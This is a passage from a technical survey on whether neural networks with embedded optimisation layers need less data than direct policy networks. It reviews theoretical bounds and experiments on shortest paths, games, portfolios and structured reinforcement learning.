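Giving the network the constraint helps less than the number of lists it rules out would suggest. Without the constraint there are 2⁵⁰ possible lists of zeros and ones, about 1.1 quadrillion. The limit of ten removes all but one in 110,000 of them, but it lowers the logarithm of their number only from 34.7 to 23.1, or by a third. If the network is given the objective, it doesn't have to learn how the worths of several projects combine, which is trivial for a sum and harder for a grid with different penalties for shortage and excess.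 A network given both still has to learn the minimisation, which the DC3 networks did only imperfectly.

### Bounds on one side only

The bound of El Balghiti and colleagues doesn't show that an optimiser saves data. Its proof depends on how many different decisions a model can produce, whether or not an optimiser produces them. The bound therefore also covers a direct network whose outputs are always corners of the feasible set, with that network's own value of D. A large network will usually have a larger D than a scorer with five weights, but a higher upper bound doesn't show that the network needs more data. El Balghiti and colleagues list matching lower bounds as future work.

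They also prove a bound for feasible sets with a curved boundary, such as a ball. This bound doesn't explicitly include the number of features or decision variables, but it depends on how often the predicted costs are close to zero, where a small error can change the decision a lot. The funding problem's feasible set has corners instead of a curved boundary, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

Parmentier's theorem has a similar limitation. It concerns models trained with random noise in their weights, which smooths out the flat steps in the cost. Let the model have d weights between −M and M, let σ be the strength of the noise, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's average loss exceeds that of the best weights in this range by at most

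24√π · Md / (σ√n) + √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ).

The guarantee does not depend on the size of the decision problem, so it is the same for rounds with 50 projects as for rounds with 5,000. Parmentier's vehicle-scheduling experiments used test problems whose structures were absent from the training set. A second theorem covers models that could, with suitable weights, guarantee decisions within some fraction of the optimum. It shows that the trained model approaches the same guarantee on average as n grows. Both theorems assume that training finds the best weights for the noisy training loss.

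However, the proof of the first theorem works for any bounded loss that depends on d weights, whether or not the model contains an optimiser. Its guarantee is stronger when there are fewer weights. The optimiser helps indirectly, by letting a model with five weights choose sensibly from 10.3 billion possibilities.

*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) defines a network as aligned with an algorithm if each of its modules can carry out one step of the algorithm and every step is easy to learn. It measures alignment as the number of modules times the number of examples that the hardest step requires. Its theorem states that this many examples are enough to learn the whole task, up to constant factors in the error and the probability of failure. The theorem assumes that the modules train one after another with correct labels for every intermediate result, and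 that small errors don't grow much from one module to the next.

They illustrate this with the sum of squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects. The bound for an ordinary network is about ℓ² times the bound for a graph neural network, which applies one small module to every pair. With 50 objects, the factor is 2,500. Both are upper bounds, so again the ratio doesn't prove a gap in the data actually needed. The researchers also acknowledge that real training has no intermediate labels, and leave the analysis of end-to-end training to future work.

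Their experiments are more persuasive. In one task, networks had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable treasures in a list. An ordinary network was right in 9% of test cases. Deep Sets, which applies the same small network to every object and adds up the results, was right in 96%. But when the researchers sorted the treasures by value first, the ordinary network got every case right. All the networks had fitted their training data perfectly, so the 9% was a failure to generalise. Sorting is also all the optimiser does in the funding example.

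Another task was a shortest-path problem with unknown costs. Doubling the training examples from 40,000 to 80,000 increased the accuracy of a graph network with four rounds of message passing by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets. The graph network contained no optimiser, but its layers followed the steps of a shortest-path algorithm, and it learned what to do in each step.

### A proved gap in control

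To prove that one method needs more data, a theorem has to show that it can't do better than some level and that the other method can. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, do this for a standard control problem. A system's state s consists of n numbers and changes according to

sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Buₜ + noise,

where a controller chooses the d inputs in u to keep the state close to zero. The matrices A and B are unknown. The model-based method estimates them by least squares and calculates the best controller for the estimates. The model-free method, policy gradient, adjusts the controller by trial and error. It subtracts a baseline from the observed costs to reduce noise, and Tu and Recht consider three versions. The table gives the excess cost after N trials of T steps each, leaving out constants.

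| Method | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| Estimate the system, then calculate the controller | At most nd/N |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | At least T²n³d/N |
| Policy gradient, true value function as baseline | At least Tn²d/N |
| Policy gradient, true advantage function | At least nd²/N |

The value function gives the expected future cost from each state, and the advantage function measures how much better or worse an input is than the controller's usual choice. In practice a learner would have to estimate both, so the last two rows make policy gradient look better than it would be. Tu and Recht also prove that no method can improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor for these systems.

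The theorem rests on narrow assumptions: inputs carry no penalty and can completely cancel the controllable part of the state, N tends to infinity, and policy gradient uses one particular step size. It does not cover model-free methods other than policy gradient.

Learning the controller directly takes more trials than learning the model, even though the controller is simpler. The controller has nd entries, while A and B together have n² + nd, and both methods can represent the best controller exactly. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute Tu and Recht's gap mostly to feedback. At every step, the model-based learner observes a whole new state, while the model-free learner uses only a single number.

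This explanation limits what the result implies for contextual optimisation. If the record contains the full y for every past case, a direct policy network trained on the task loss can calculate the loss of any decision and its gradient, so it has the same information as the predictor. The gap is more relevant when the record contains only the losses of decisions that were actually taken.

### Seeing the intermediate steps

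*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025), a recent theoretical paper on language models, isolates the effect of feedback. It considers a learner that has to reproduce the result of applying the same unknown step T times. The training examples show every intermediate result in one version and only the final answer in the other.

Suppose a procedure runs for T steps, and the possible steps have VC dimension D (the Natarajan dimension for yes-or-no answers). Joshi and colleagues construct families of steps for which any learner given fewer than DT/2 examples showing only the final answer has an error of at least 25%, with probability 0.8. If the examples also show the intermediate results, a number proportional to D log T is enough for a fixed accuracy. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removes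 the dependence on T from this second figure, so the gap between the two can grow without limit as the procedure gets longer.

The difference can also be absent. Hanneke and colleagues show that when a learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs can stay the same as T grows, increase linearly, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of steps. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) limits how large the difference can be. If a learner that sees intermediate results needs n examples to reach an error of ε/24, a learner that sees only final answers needs at most 40Tn/ε + 1 examples to reach an error of ε.

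In contextual optimisation, y is an intermediate result and z is the final answer. These theorems therefore support training on records of demand, prices or travel times rather than on records of good decisions alone. They don't show that an optimiser itself helps, because both learners have to learn the step from y to z.

### Certifying very rare failures

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares a single network that drives a car with a system of separate modules. Its argument concerns the data needed to check a system. If a network fails once in a million cases, testers need about a million cases to see one failure, so they cannot certify a failure rate of ε with far fewer than 1/ε examples.

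A modular system may fail only if several things go wrong together. For example, the camera and the radar may both have to miss a car in a dangerous position. Suppose three such events each have a probability of one in a million, and each is at most 1.1 times as likely once the others have happened. The probability of all three is then at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the bound in the paper, roughly 16 million examples without any of the three events are enough to establish the individual rates with 95% confidence. Testing the combined rate directly would take around 10¹⁸ examples.

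This gap is proved and very large, but the proof assumes that the failures are nearly independent, and sixteen million examples are too few to verify that at the required precision. The modular system also needs labels for each module. The advantage matters mainly for tiny failure rates, whereas most experiments on constrained decisions compare regrets of a few per cent.

### Simple dynamics, complicated policies

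Dong and colleagues show that a policy can be far more complex than the system it controls. In their example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Action 0 drops the first digit and shifts the rest one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2⁻ᴴ, which, ignoring carries, flips digit H. The reward is about 1 whenever the first digit is 1.

The best policy checks digit H + 1, which is about to move into position H, and flips it if it is 0, so that the digits are ones by the time they reach the front. Each action's effect on the state is a function with at most three linear pieces, but the policy switches every time digit H + 1 changes, which gives it 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, or 2,048 for H = 10. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces a piecewise linear policy needs to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward grows exponentially with H. A planner that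 knows the dynamics can find the right action by trying sequences of actions.

The researchers also generated 1,000 random systems with at most four pieces and a horizon of ten steps. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When they used a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of systems. On robotics benchmarks, however, they found no case in which a large enough network couldn't represent a good policy.

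Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, connect this to hard combinatorial problems. They build decision processes around 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of logical clauses. A small network with a fixed number of layers can represent the rules of such a process. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, however, no network with a fixed number of layers can represent the best policy unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. They also construct another class of processes in which the policy is as easy to represent as the rules.

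These results mainly concern approximation error. They show that a direct network may have to be impractically large, however many examples it is trained on. This is a serious argument for keeping a search procedure in models for routing and scheduling, which include many problems as hard as 3-SAT. However, the search may also take a very long time on these problems.

Dong and colleagues point out that a system can also be more complicated than the policy for acting in it. Part of the system may behave in an arbitrarily complicated way without affecting the reward. A model of the whole system then has to describe behaviour that the policy can ignore.

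### When the decision is easier

The newsvendor problem of choosing a stock level is a practical case of this. Let each unit of shortage cost 3 and each unit of surplus cost 1. *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* (2021) gives a formula for the average cost of ordering z units. With shortage cost b, surplus cost h and F(u) for the probability that demand is at most u, it is

b(E[y] − z) + (b + h) ∫₀ᶻ F(u) du.

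Setting the derivative to zero gives F(z) = b/(b + h), which is 3/4 here. The best order is therefore the 75% quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below three times out of four.

Suppose each unsold unit costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 3, and demand is 10 on 60% of days and 50 on the rest. The best order is 50, with an average cost of 24. Ordering the average demand of 26 costs 38.4, so the optimiser needs the demand distribution rather than an ordinary point forecast. With 50 possible demand levels, that distribution takes 49 numbers for each input x, while the policy is one number for each x. The best order would still be 50 if the probability of high demand were 30% or 90% instead of 40%, so most errors in the estimated distribution wouldn't change the decision.

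A direct policy network trained on the task loss learns this quantile without estimating anything else. A designer could also train a predictor to output the quantile and pass it to an optimiser as if it were the known demand, but the optimiser would return it unchanged. The third step of the argument for optimisation layers fails here because the two functions combined are simpler than the first one alone.

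Learning the decision directly can take more data than learning the quantities behind it, even though there is less to learn. Suppose the designer knows that demand is normally distributed, so the 75% quantile is the mean plus 0.67 standard deviations. In large samples, reading the quantile directly off past demand takes about 1.5 times as many observations as estimating the mean and standard deviation to get equally precise orders. This is because the direct estimate depends mostly on how many observations fall on each side of the quantile, whereas the estimate of the mean uses the value of every observation. The advantage of estimating the mean and standard deviation can disappear if demand isn't normal.

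Without such an assumption, estimating a whole distribution can be infeasible. Schiffer and colleagues recall that researchers in image segmentation once tried to estimate the joint distribution of all the unknowns before searching for the best labelling. This often failed because the amount of data required grows exponentially. Later researchers kept the optimiser but trained its input scores so that it produced good labellings, much as decision-focused training does.

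Constraints make the newsvendor's decision harder again. Suppose the shop sells many products with the same costs, and they share a limited amount of shelf space. If the space runs out, the best order for each product satisfies F(z) = (3 − λ)/4, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the space limit. With λ = 1, the shop should order the median demand for every product instead of the 75% quantile. The value of λ depends on the demand for all the products, so estimating a separate quantile for each product is no longer enough. Given the demand distributions, an optimiser can find λ by a simple one-dimensional search. A direct network has to learn how λ varies from one day to the next, just as it had to learn the cut-off for ten grants.

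## What direct comparisons on routing, control and portfolios show

Proofs can show that one approach needs more data than the other for some family of problems, but only experiments can measure the difference for ordinary networks on practical tasks. A clean experiment would train two networks, one with an optimisation layer and one without, on the same records with the same loss, and repeat the comparison at several training-set sizes. The best-known comparisons don't meet this standard, usually because they change something else along with the layer or use only one training-set size.

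### Shortest paths on Warcraft maps

In *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019), Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues built square grid maps from the terrain graphics of the computer game Warcraft II. Crossing a cell carries a numerical weight that depends on its terrain. A model receives a picture of the map and has to find the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the lowest total weight. The training examples pair each picture with this path but don't include the weights.

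Their model first uses a convolutional network, a type designed for images, to estimate a cost for every cell. Dijkstra's algorithm, an exact method for shortest paths, then finds the path with the lowest total estimated cost. Training minimises the Hamming distance, the number of cells where the model's path differs from the correct one. For comparison, the researchers trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network, without a solver.

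They also tried two other tasks. In one, the model is given a set of national flags and has to find the shortest round trip through the countries' capitals. In the other, it is given a grid of handwritten digits and has to divide the grid into neighbouring pairs so that the resulting two-digit numbers have the smallest possible sum. Every task had 10,000 training examples at each size. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the whole answer was optimal.

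| Task and size | With solver, training | With solver, test | ResNet18, training | ResNet18, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, 12 × 12 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 23.0 |
| Map, 18 × 18 | 98.9 | 94.4 | 99.9 | 0.7 |
| Map, 24 × 24 | 97.8 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Map, 30 × 30 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 flags | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 1.9 |
| 40 flags | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| Digits, 4 × 4 | 99.97 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
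| Digits, 8 × 8 | 99.95 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
| Digits, 24 × 24 | 95.6 | 92.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 |

ResNet18 fitted nearly all of its training examples, so it was large enough for them and its training didn't get stuck. It failed on new cases, which points to estimation error, which more data should reduce. In the digit task, its accuracy fell as the number of possible pairings grew. A 4 × 4 grid can be divided into pairs in only 36 ways, and ResNet18 found the best one in 92.5% of new cases. An 8 × 8 grid can be divided in about 13 million ways, and with the same number of training examples, ResNet18 found the best one in 8.3% of new cases.

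The scoring exaggerates the difference, however, because one wrong cell counts as a complete failure. If a network marked each of the 144 cells on a 12 × 12 map correctly with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it would get the whole map right only 24% of the time. On a 30 × 30 map, it would almost never do so. ResNet18's outputs may therefore have been much closer to the right paths than a score of zero suggests.

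Many of ResNet18's errors were probably violated constraints. Five capitals allow 12 round trips, so choosing one at random would be right 8% of the time. ResNet18 was right 1.9% of the time, which suggests that its outputs often weren't round trips. A designer could replace an invalid path with the nearest valid one, but finding that path is itself a path-finding problem. As with the foundation's three grants, the repair would put an optimiser back into the model.

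The structured model also had an advantage besides the solver. In the flag task, it applied one convolutional network to each flag separately and only had to learn where 100 capitals are. The positions it learned matched the real map. A direct network could share weights across flags in the same way, but ResNet18, a general image network, does not. Vlastelica and colleagues included it only as a "sanity check", to show that the tasks were too complex for standard architectures. They didn't look for the best network without a solver or vary the number of examples.

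Later work shows that the structured model needs far fewer than 10,000 maps. In *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making*, Hoppe, Baty and colleagues (2025) trained one to imitate the best paths on 120 maps of the smallest size. On new maps, its average path cost was 30.5, compared with 29.8 for the best paths and 43.5 for a straight line between the corners. They didn't train a network without a solver on the same 120 maps, so the result doesn't show how well such a network would do with as little data.

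### Differentiating through a black box

Like the choice of the top three projects, Dijkstra's algorithm has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Black-box differentiation, the method behind the structured models in the table, gets a useful signal by running the solver twice:

1. Run the solver on the predicted costs ŷ to get a decision z.
2. Calculate g, the gradient of the loss with respect to z, as if the entries of z could vary continuously.
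3. Run the solver on the altered costs ŷ + λg to get a second decision z′.
4. Use (z′ − z)/λ as the gradient with respect to ŷ.

Suppose two routes have predicted costs of 3 and 5. The solver picks the first, so z = (1, 0), but the second is actually cheaper. Increasing the first entry of z would raise the Hamming distance and increasing the second would lower it, so g = (1, −1). With λ = 10, the altered costs are 13 and −5, and the solver switches to the second route. The gradient is then (−0.1, 0.1), so gradient descent raises the predicted cost of the first route and lowers that of the second.

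With λ = 0.5, the altered costs would be 3.5 and 4.5, so the solver would pick the first route again and the gradient would be zero. The step has to be large enough to change the decision, so λ isn't set to a small number as in an ordinary numerical derivative. The experiments used values of about 10 to 20, and the exact choice made little difference.

The result is the exact gradient of a continuous function that joins the flat steps of the loss with slopes. A larger λ widens the slopes, but the function then follows the original loss less closely. The method works with any unmodified solver for a linear objective. *Backpropagation through Combinatorial Algorithms* (2022) found that an even simpler rule, which treats the solver as an identity function when passing gradients back, does about as well. On 32 × 32 Warcraft maps, both led to paths with a total weight only about 1% above the minimum.

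### Games with few training levels

In *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization*, Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius (2021) varied the amount of training data. They applied black-box differentiation to video games in which a character must cross a grid, sometimes with moving obstacles. One network takes two successive frames and predicts the cost of entering every cell at each of the next few time steps. A second predicts where the character is and where it should go.

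The solver then finds the route through space and time with the lowest total weight. Its graph has a separate copy of every cell for each time step, so the character can also wait in place. The character makes the first move of the plan, and the model plans again from the next frames, an approach called model-predictive control.

The models learn from an expert's routes. Training also slightly raises the costs the solver receives for cells on the expert's route and slightly lowers them for all other cells. The predicted costs must therefore favour the expert's route by a margin, so that small errors on a new level don't change the route.

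The researchers compared this with three methods that have no planner. Behaviour cloning trains a ResNet18 to copy the expert's next move from the same recordings. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, improves a policy by trial and error in small steps. DrAC, also a reinforcement learning method, alters the training images to help the policy generalise.

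The tests used levels that had not appeared in training. In a maze game, the planning model solved nearly 80% of them after training on 100 levels. Neither PPO nor DrAC reached that rate with 1,000 training levels. Trained on 1,000 levels, the planning model matched PPO trained on 200,000. In a game of dodging moving boxes on a 5 × 5 grid, it solved a third of 1,000 test levels after training on 30 expert routes, while behaviour cloning solved fewer than 50.

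The 200 to 1 ratio in the maze is the most direct measurement of data savings among these comparisons, but it counts only levels, not the information each method received for each level. The planning model learned from an expert's routes, while PPO had 200 million time steps to find good routes itself. The comparison with behaviour cloning is fairer because both methods learned from the same expert. But the planning model also received labels for the character's position and destination, and Vlastelica and colleagues gave it the grid's layout and the effect of each of the five actions.

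Behaviour cloning also reached nearly 100% on its training levels, so its problem was again generalisation. It predicted only one move at a time, so its outputs couldn't break a rule about valid routes, as the Warcraft paths could. The planner's advantage in these games therefore came from choosing better moves, apart from whatever the extra labels contributed.

In a road-crossing game, however, DrAC succeeded more often than the planning model, although the planning model took shorter routes. The researchers had modified that game to fit a grid, and they had deliberately chosen games whose structure suited the planner. They acknowledge that needing to know the grid in advance is a limitation.

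Amos and colleagues proposed differentiable model-predictive control in 2018, which also makes a planner part of the policy but uses a model of how the system moves instead of a grid of costs. Uysal, Li and Mulvey (2021) describe it in *End-to-End Risk Budgeting Portfolio Optimization with Neural Networks* as needing much less computation and memory than the traditional approach.

### Risk budgets and direct portfolio weights

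Uysal, Li and Mulvey applied the two designs to investment. Their "model-free" network is a direct policy network that turns market data into portfolio weights. Their "model-based" network first outputs a risk budget, the share of the portfolio's total risk that each asset should contribute. An optimisation layer then finds weights that match the budget.

Let z be the portfolio weights and Σ the matrix that measures how the assets' returns vary together. Asset i contributes the fraction

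zᵢ(Σz)ᵢ / zᵀΣz

of the portfolio's variance, and the layer makes this equal to the asset's budget bᵢ. Take two unrelated assets, one with twice the volatility of the other. If each should contribute half of the risk, the calmer asset gets two thirds of the money. If the calmer asset should contribute 80% of the risk, it gets 80% of the money.

Unlike demand or travel time, a risk budget has no true value that anyone could record. The layer's objective also differs from the task loss, because the layer matches risks to budgets while training maximises the Sharpe ratio. The layer therefore supplies a financial rule of thumb, much as Bengio's trading module did, and training optimises the real objective.

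Between 2017 and 2021, the model-based network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16, compared with 0.79 for a portfolio with equal risk budgets and 0.83 for one with equal amounts of money in every asset. Adding a mechanism that drops unpromising assets raised the network's ratio to 1.24. These figures compare a network that includes the layer against fixed rules, so they don't measure what the layer adds to a network. They do suggest that the gain didn't come from the layer's default, because a network that learned nothing and gave every asset the same risk budget would have had a ratio of 0.79, slightly lower than that of the portfolio with equal amounts of money.

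Chance may explain part of the result. In *Deep Declarative Risk Budgeting Portfolios*, Parra-Diaz and Castro-Iragorri (2025) repeated the model-based experiment, training the network from 15 random starting points. The experiment covered seven exchange-traded funds and used about 35% of the data for training, 25% for tuning and 40% for testing. At one point the best and worst runs were 20 percentage points of cumulative return apart, and the researchers concluded that an unlucky start could earn an investor less than equal risk budgets would.

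They addressed this by keeping each asset's risk budget from falling close to zero before passing it to the layer. Together with some changes to the network and its training, this reduced the spread to below 1%, and the model still beat equal risk budgets. The instability had come from the connection between the network and the layer, so a single run of the original model would have been a poor test of the design.

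Later portfolio studies haven't settled the comparison either. According to *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025), Yu and colleagues put an optimisation layer inside a reinforcement learning agent, which outperformed both an equally weighted portfolio and a conventional optimised portfolio on 47 Chinese stocks. *Deep Parametric Portfolio Policies* reports gains from using deep networks instead of linear models as investment policies. Neither result comes from comparing a network with an optimisation layer to one without.

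### Better losses for discrete decisions

An optimisation layer's results in a comparison also depend on how researchers train it. One common way to train through a discrete solver is to smooth the problem by allowing fractional decisions and adding a small quadratic term to the objective, so that the solution moves gradually from one decision to another. Researchers can then compute the gradient of the regret from the KKT conditions.

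*Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* argues that this only moves the difficulty elsewhere. Its example is to

minimise yz subject to 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.

Suppose the decision is to choose z between 0 and 1 to minimise yz, using a prediction ŷ in place of y. If the real y is 4, the best decision is z = 0, but a negative ŷ leads to z = 1 and a regret of 4. Adding (μ/2)z² to the objective changes the solution to −ŷ/μ when ŷ is between −μ and 0, but leaves it at 1 when ŷ is below −μ. With μ = 6 and ŷ = −10, the regret is still 4 and its gradient with respect to ŷ is still zero. A much larger μ would make the gradient nonzero over a wider range of predictions, but it would also push the solution towards zero for almost any prediction.

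SPO+, the surrogate loss that Elmachtoub and Grigas derived, avoids this. Let z*(c) be the solver's decision for costs c. The loss is

(2ŷ − y)ᵀz*(y) − (2ŷ − y)ᵀz*(2ŷ − y),

and its gradient is 2[z*(y) − z*(2ŷ − y)]. It is convex in the prediction and never smaller than the regret. In the example, 2ŷ − y is −24, so the solver chooses z = 1 while the best decision is 0. The gradient is −2, and gradient descent raises the prediction as it should.

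The formula also creates a margin. If the two routes with predicted costs of 3 and 5 have real costs of 5 and 3, the values of 2ŷ − y are 1 and 7, so the solver picks the first route and the gradient is (−2, 2). Training continues until the first predicted cost exceeds the second by at least 1, half the real difference, so a prediction that only just gets the order right is still corrected.

SPO+ and a related surrogate loss outperformed training on the regret through the same smoothed solver on shortest-path, knapsack and warehouse-placement problems, each tested at two sizes. On larger problems, a surrogate loss combined with a fast approximate solver performed about as well as the leading methods and often took a third of the training time.

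All these models kept the optimiser and learned from the same data, so the improvement came from training alone.

### Averages over noisy scores

Another repair is to add random noise to the scores before solving. Suppose the foundation funds one of two projects, with predicted scores of 1.0 and 1.2. The solver picks the second, and raising the first score to 1.1 doesn't change that. If we instead add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both scores and solve many times, the first project is picked 44% of the time with a score of 1.0 and 47% with a score of 1.1. The average decision now changes smoothly with the score, although each decision still switches abruptly between projects.

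A Fenchel–Young loss uses this average to compare scores with a target decision. Write θ for the scores and â for the target. The loss is

Ω*(θ) + Ω(â) − θᵀâ.

With random noise, Ω*(θ) is the average of the highest total score any feasible decision achieves, and Ω is its convex conjugate. Ω(â) doesn't depend on θ, so only the other two terms affect training. The loss is never negative, is convex in θ, and is zero when the average decision equals the target.

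Its gradient is the average decision minus the target. In the example, if the first project is the right choice, the target is (1, 0) and the average decision is (0.44, 0.56). The gradient is (−0.56, 0.56), so training raises the first score and lowers the second. The gradient shrinks as the noisy solver chooses the first project more often. Calculating the gradient requires calling the solver several times but not differentiating it.

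This works well when the training data contain good decisions to use as targets. Structured Reinforcement Learning, a method from Hoppe and colleagues, is designed to train without such decisions by constructing its own targets from the rewards that follow a series of actions.

### Structured Reinforcement Learning

The policy, or actor, consists of a neural network that turns the current state into scores and a solver that finds the feasible action with the highest total score. A separate network, the critic, estimates how much reward an action will bring in the long run. Training works as follows:

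1. Add noise to the scores, let the solver choose an action, carry it out and store what happened.
2. Take a stored state and calculate its scores with the current network.
3. Make up to 40 noisy copies of those scores and run the solver on each to get candidate actions.
4. Use the critic to estimate the value of every candidate.
5. Average the candidates with weights that rise with their estimated values. This average is the target.
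6. Adjust the actor to reduce the Fenchel–Young loss between its scores and the target.
7. Adjust the critic so that its estimate moves closer to the reward received plus the estimated value of what comes next.

The weights in step 5 come from a softmax with a temperature. For example, one candidate might fund the first project and have a value of 10, while another funds the second and has a value of 12. A temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so the target is (0.12, 0.88). This target isn't a feasible action, but it doesn't need to be, because the agent never carries it out. A lower temperature would move the target closer to the best candidate.

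The critic only evaluates the candidates. Searching all feasible actions for the one with the highest estimated value would be a hard optimisation problem, because the critic can be any nonlinear network. Hoppe and colleagues show that, for one-off decisions with a fixed critic, their update is a sampled version of an existing optimisation algorithm, but they don't prove that the full method converges.

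They tested it on three tasks with a series of decisions:

- **Vehicle dispatch.** Customers appear over eight stages, and the agent decides whom to serve now and by which routes.
- **Product display.** The agent shows a customer 4 of 20 products at each of 80 steps, and a purchase makes that product more attractive later.
- **Robot paths.** A robot on a 20 × 20 grid travels to a series of targets, and the cells it crosses also change a multiplier on all its later costs.

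The table compares the method's average test results over ten runs with those of PPO, imitation of an expert's actions through a Fenchel–Young loss, the expert itself, and a simple greedy rule. Lower is better for costs and higher for revenue.

| Task | Expert | Greedy rule | Imitation | PPO | Structured Reinforcement Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dispatch, cost | 25.5 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 32.5 | 27.3 |
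| Product display, revenue | 583.2 | 484.1 | 519.2 | 313.1 | 555.3 |
| Robot paths, cost | 1,284.9 | 1,574.4 | 1,253.5 | 3,683.9 | 280.2 |

Compared with PPO, the new method reduced costs by 16% in vehicle dispatch and by 92% in the robot task, and raised revenue by 77% in product display. It could beat the expert in the robot task because the expert minimised only the immediate cost of each path and ignored the multiplier. Policies trained to imitate the expert had the same flaw. In vehicle dispatch, the expert knew all future customers, and imitating it worked as well as the new method.

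Results also varied less between runs, but training took longer:

| Task | Imitation: spread, minutes | PPO: spread, minutes | Structured Reinforcement Learning: spread, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dispatch | 0.4, 12 | 5.6, 3 | 0.3, 31 |
| Product display | 11.9, 3 | 13.5, 5 | 1.9, 31 |
| Robot paths | 1.1, 11 | 47.0, 10 | 0.6, 34 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the test results over ten runs. Training took longer because each update called the solver up to 61 times, compared with 20 for imitation and two for PPO. With equal running time, PPO would have had about ten times as many updates in vehicle dispatch. The extra updates probably wouldn't have helped much, since its performance had levelled off after about 200 of the 400 training episodes.

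### The same solver in every method

Every method in the experiment used the same kind of scoring network followed by the same solver, including PPO, which Hoppe and colleagues call "unstructured" reinforcement learning. PPO's actions were therefore as feasible as those of the other methods. The 92% reflects the effect of training the optimisation layer differently, and the experiment can't show what would happen without the layer.

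PPO treats the solver as part of the environment. Its actions are the noisy scores passed to the solver, and it makes scores that earned more reward than expected more likely. The reward changes only when the scores change enough to alter the decision, so PPO's gradient estimates are very noisy. Structured Reinforcement Learning compares the candidate decisions themselves and uses a Fenchel–Young loss to determine which scores to raise or lower.

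Some other differences favoured the new method. In product display, PPO ran with one critic because it had failed to converge with two, though the new method did comparably well with one or two. Hoppe and colleagues also ran three single-decision tasks, where the new method improved on PPO by 5% to 54%. For these they replaced the critic with the real cost function or an average over simulated delays. Each update could then evaluate 20 to 40 candidates, so the new method got much more information about costs from the same training cases.

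PPO did worse than the greedy rule on all three sequential tasks, even though its policy included a solver. If researchers had compared a direct policy network with the PPO-trained pipeline, the direct network might have done better, and they could have blamed the optimisation layer when the problem was how the pipeline was trained.

The missing experiment would train a network with no solver on the same states and rewards. Hoppe and colleagues argue that this is impractical because the network would need one output for every feasible action. Vehicle routing has an enormous number of actions, although a network could instead build a route one stop at a time. In product display, there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 products out of 20, few enough to give each its own output. Training such a network on different numbers of episodes would have tested the claim about data directly.

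### Learning from the costs of decisions taken

Other work from 2026 continues to improve how solver-based policies are trained. *PolyStepOR* (Nguyen, Gust and Le, 2026) needs neither derivatives nor examples of optimal decisions. It changes the predictor's parameters in several directions, runs the solver with each altered predictor and moves the parameters towards the changes that led to lower real costs.

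The parameter changes have to be large enough to alter at least one decision. Otherwise all the costs are equal and don't show which direction is better. To find the smallest change that can alter a decision, Nguyen and colleagues take the gap in predicted cost between the current decision and each alternative, divide it by the fastest rate at which changing the parameters can close that gap, and use the smallest result. The method also needs many solver calls. Searching in 100 directions and their opposites with 32 training cases takes 6,400 calls per update.

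This method needs the full y for every past case, or a simulator, because it calculates the cost of untried decisions. In practice, a driver may learn only the total time the chosen route took. Benslimane, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a predict-and-optimise model from such totals in *Decision-Focused On-Policy Learning for Contextual Linear Optimization with Partial Feedback*. For each case, the model draws a random set of predicted costs, and the solver picks the best decision for them.

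The update combines two gradient estimates. One, the score-function estimate, multiplies the observed cost by the direction that would make the sampled prediction more likely, so gradient descent makes predictions that led to high costs less likely. This estimate is right on average but varies a lot, and it uses neither the constraints nor the linear form of the cost.

The plug-in estimate uses both. An additional model estimates the separate costs from the observed totals, and a surrogate loss such as SPO+ then treats these estimates as if they were the real costs. Suppose travel times don't vary, and a trip over streets A and B takes 30 minutes, one over B and C takes 50, and one over A and C takes 40. Streets A, B and C must then take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, so a route over all three would take 60. A method that learned a separate value for each route would have no estimate for that route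 until someone drove it.

A known objective can save data in this way even before the solver has chosen anything. The plug-in estimate is biased while the additional model is inaccurate, but the bias shrinks as observations accumulate. In the meantime, the score-function estimate provides a usable signal.

Benslimane and colleagues tested the combination on top-k selection, shortest paths, pricing and energy scheduling. They measured cumulative regret, which adds up losses from the first decision and so penalises slow learning. On all four tasks, the combined method had lower average cumulative regret than the contextual-bandit baselines, which learn from the reward of each chosen action. On three of the four, it also beat linear Thompson sampling, which tries out plausible linear models of the costs. The methods differ in how they explore and how they use the problem's structure, so the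 results don't show how much of the improvement came from the solver.

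## Can an unstructured network learn the algorithm from more data or computation?

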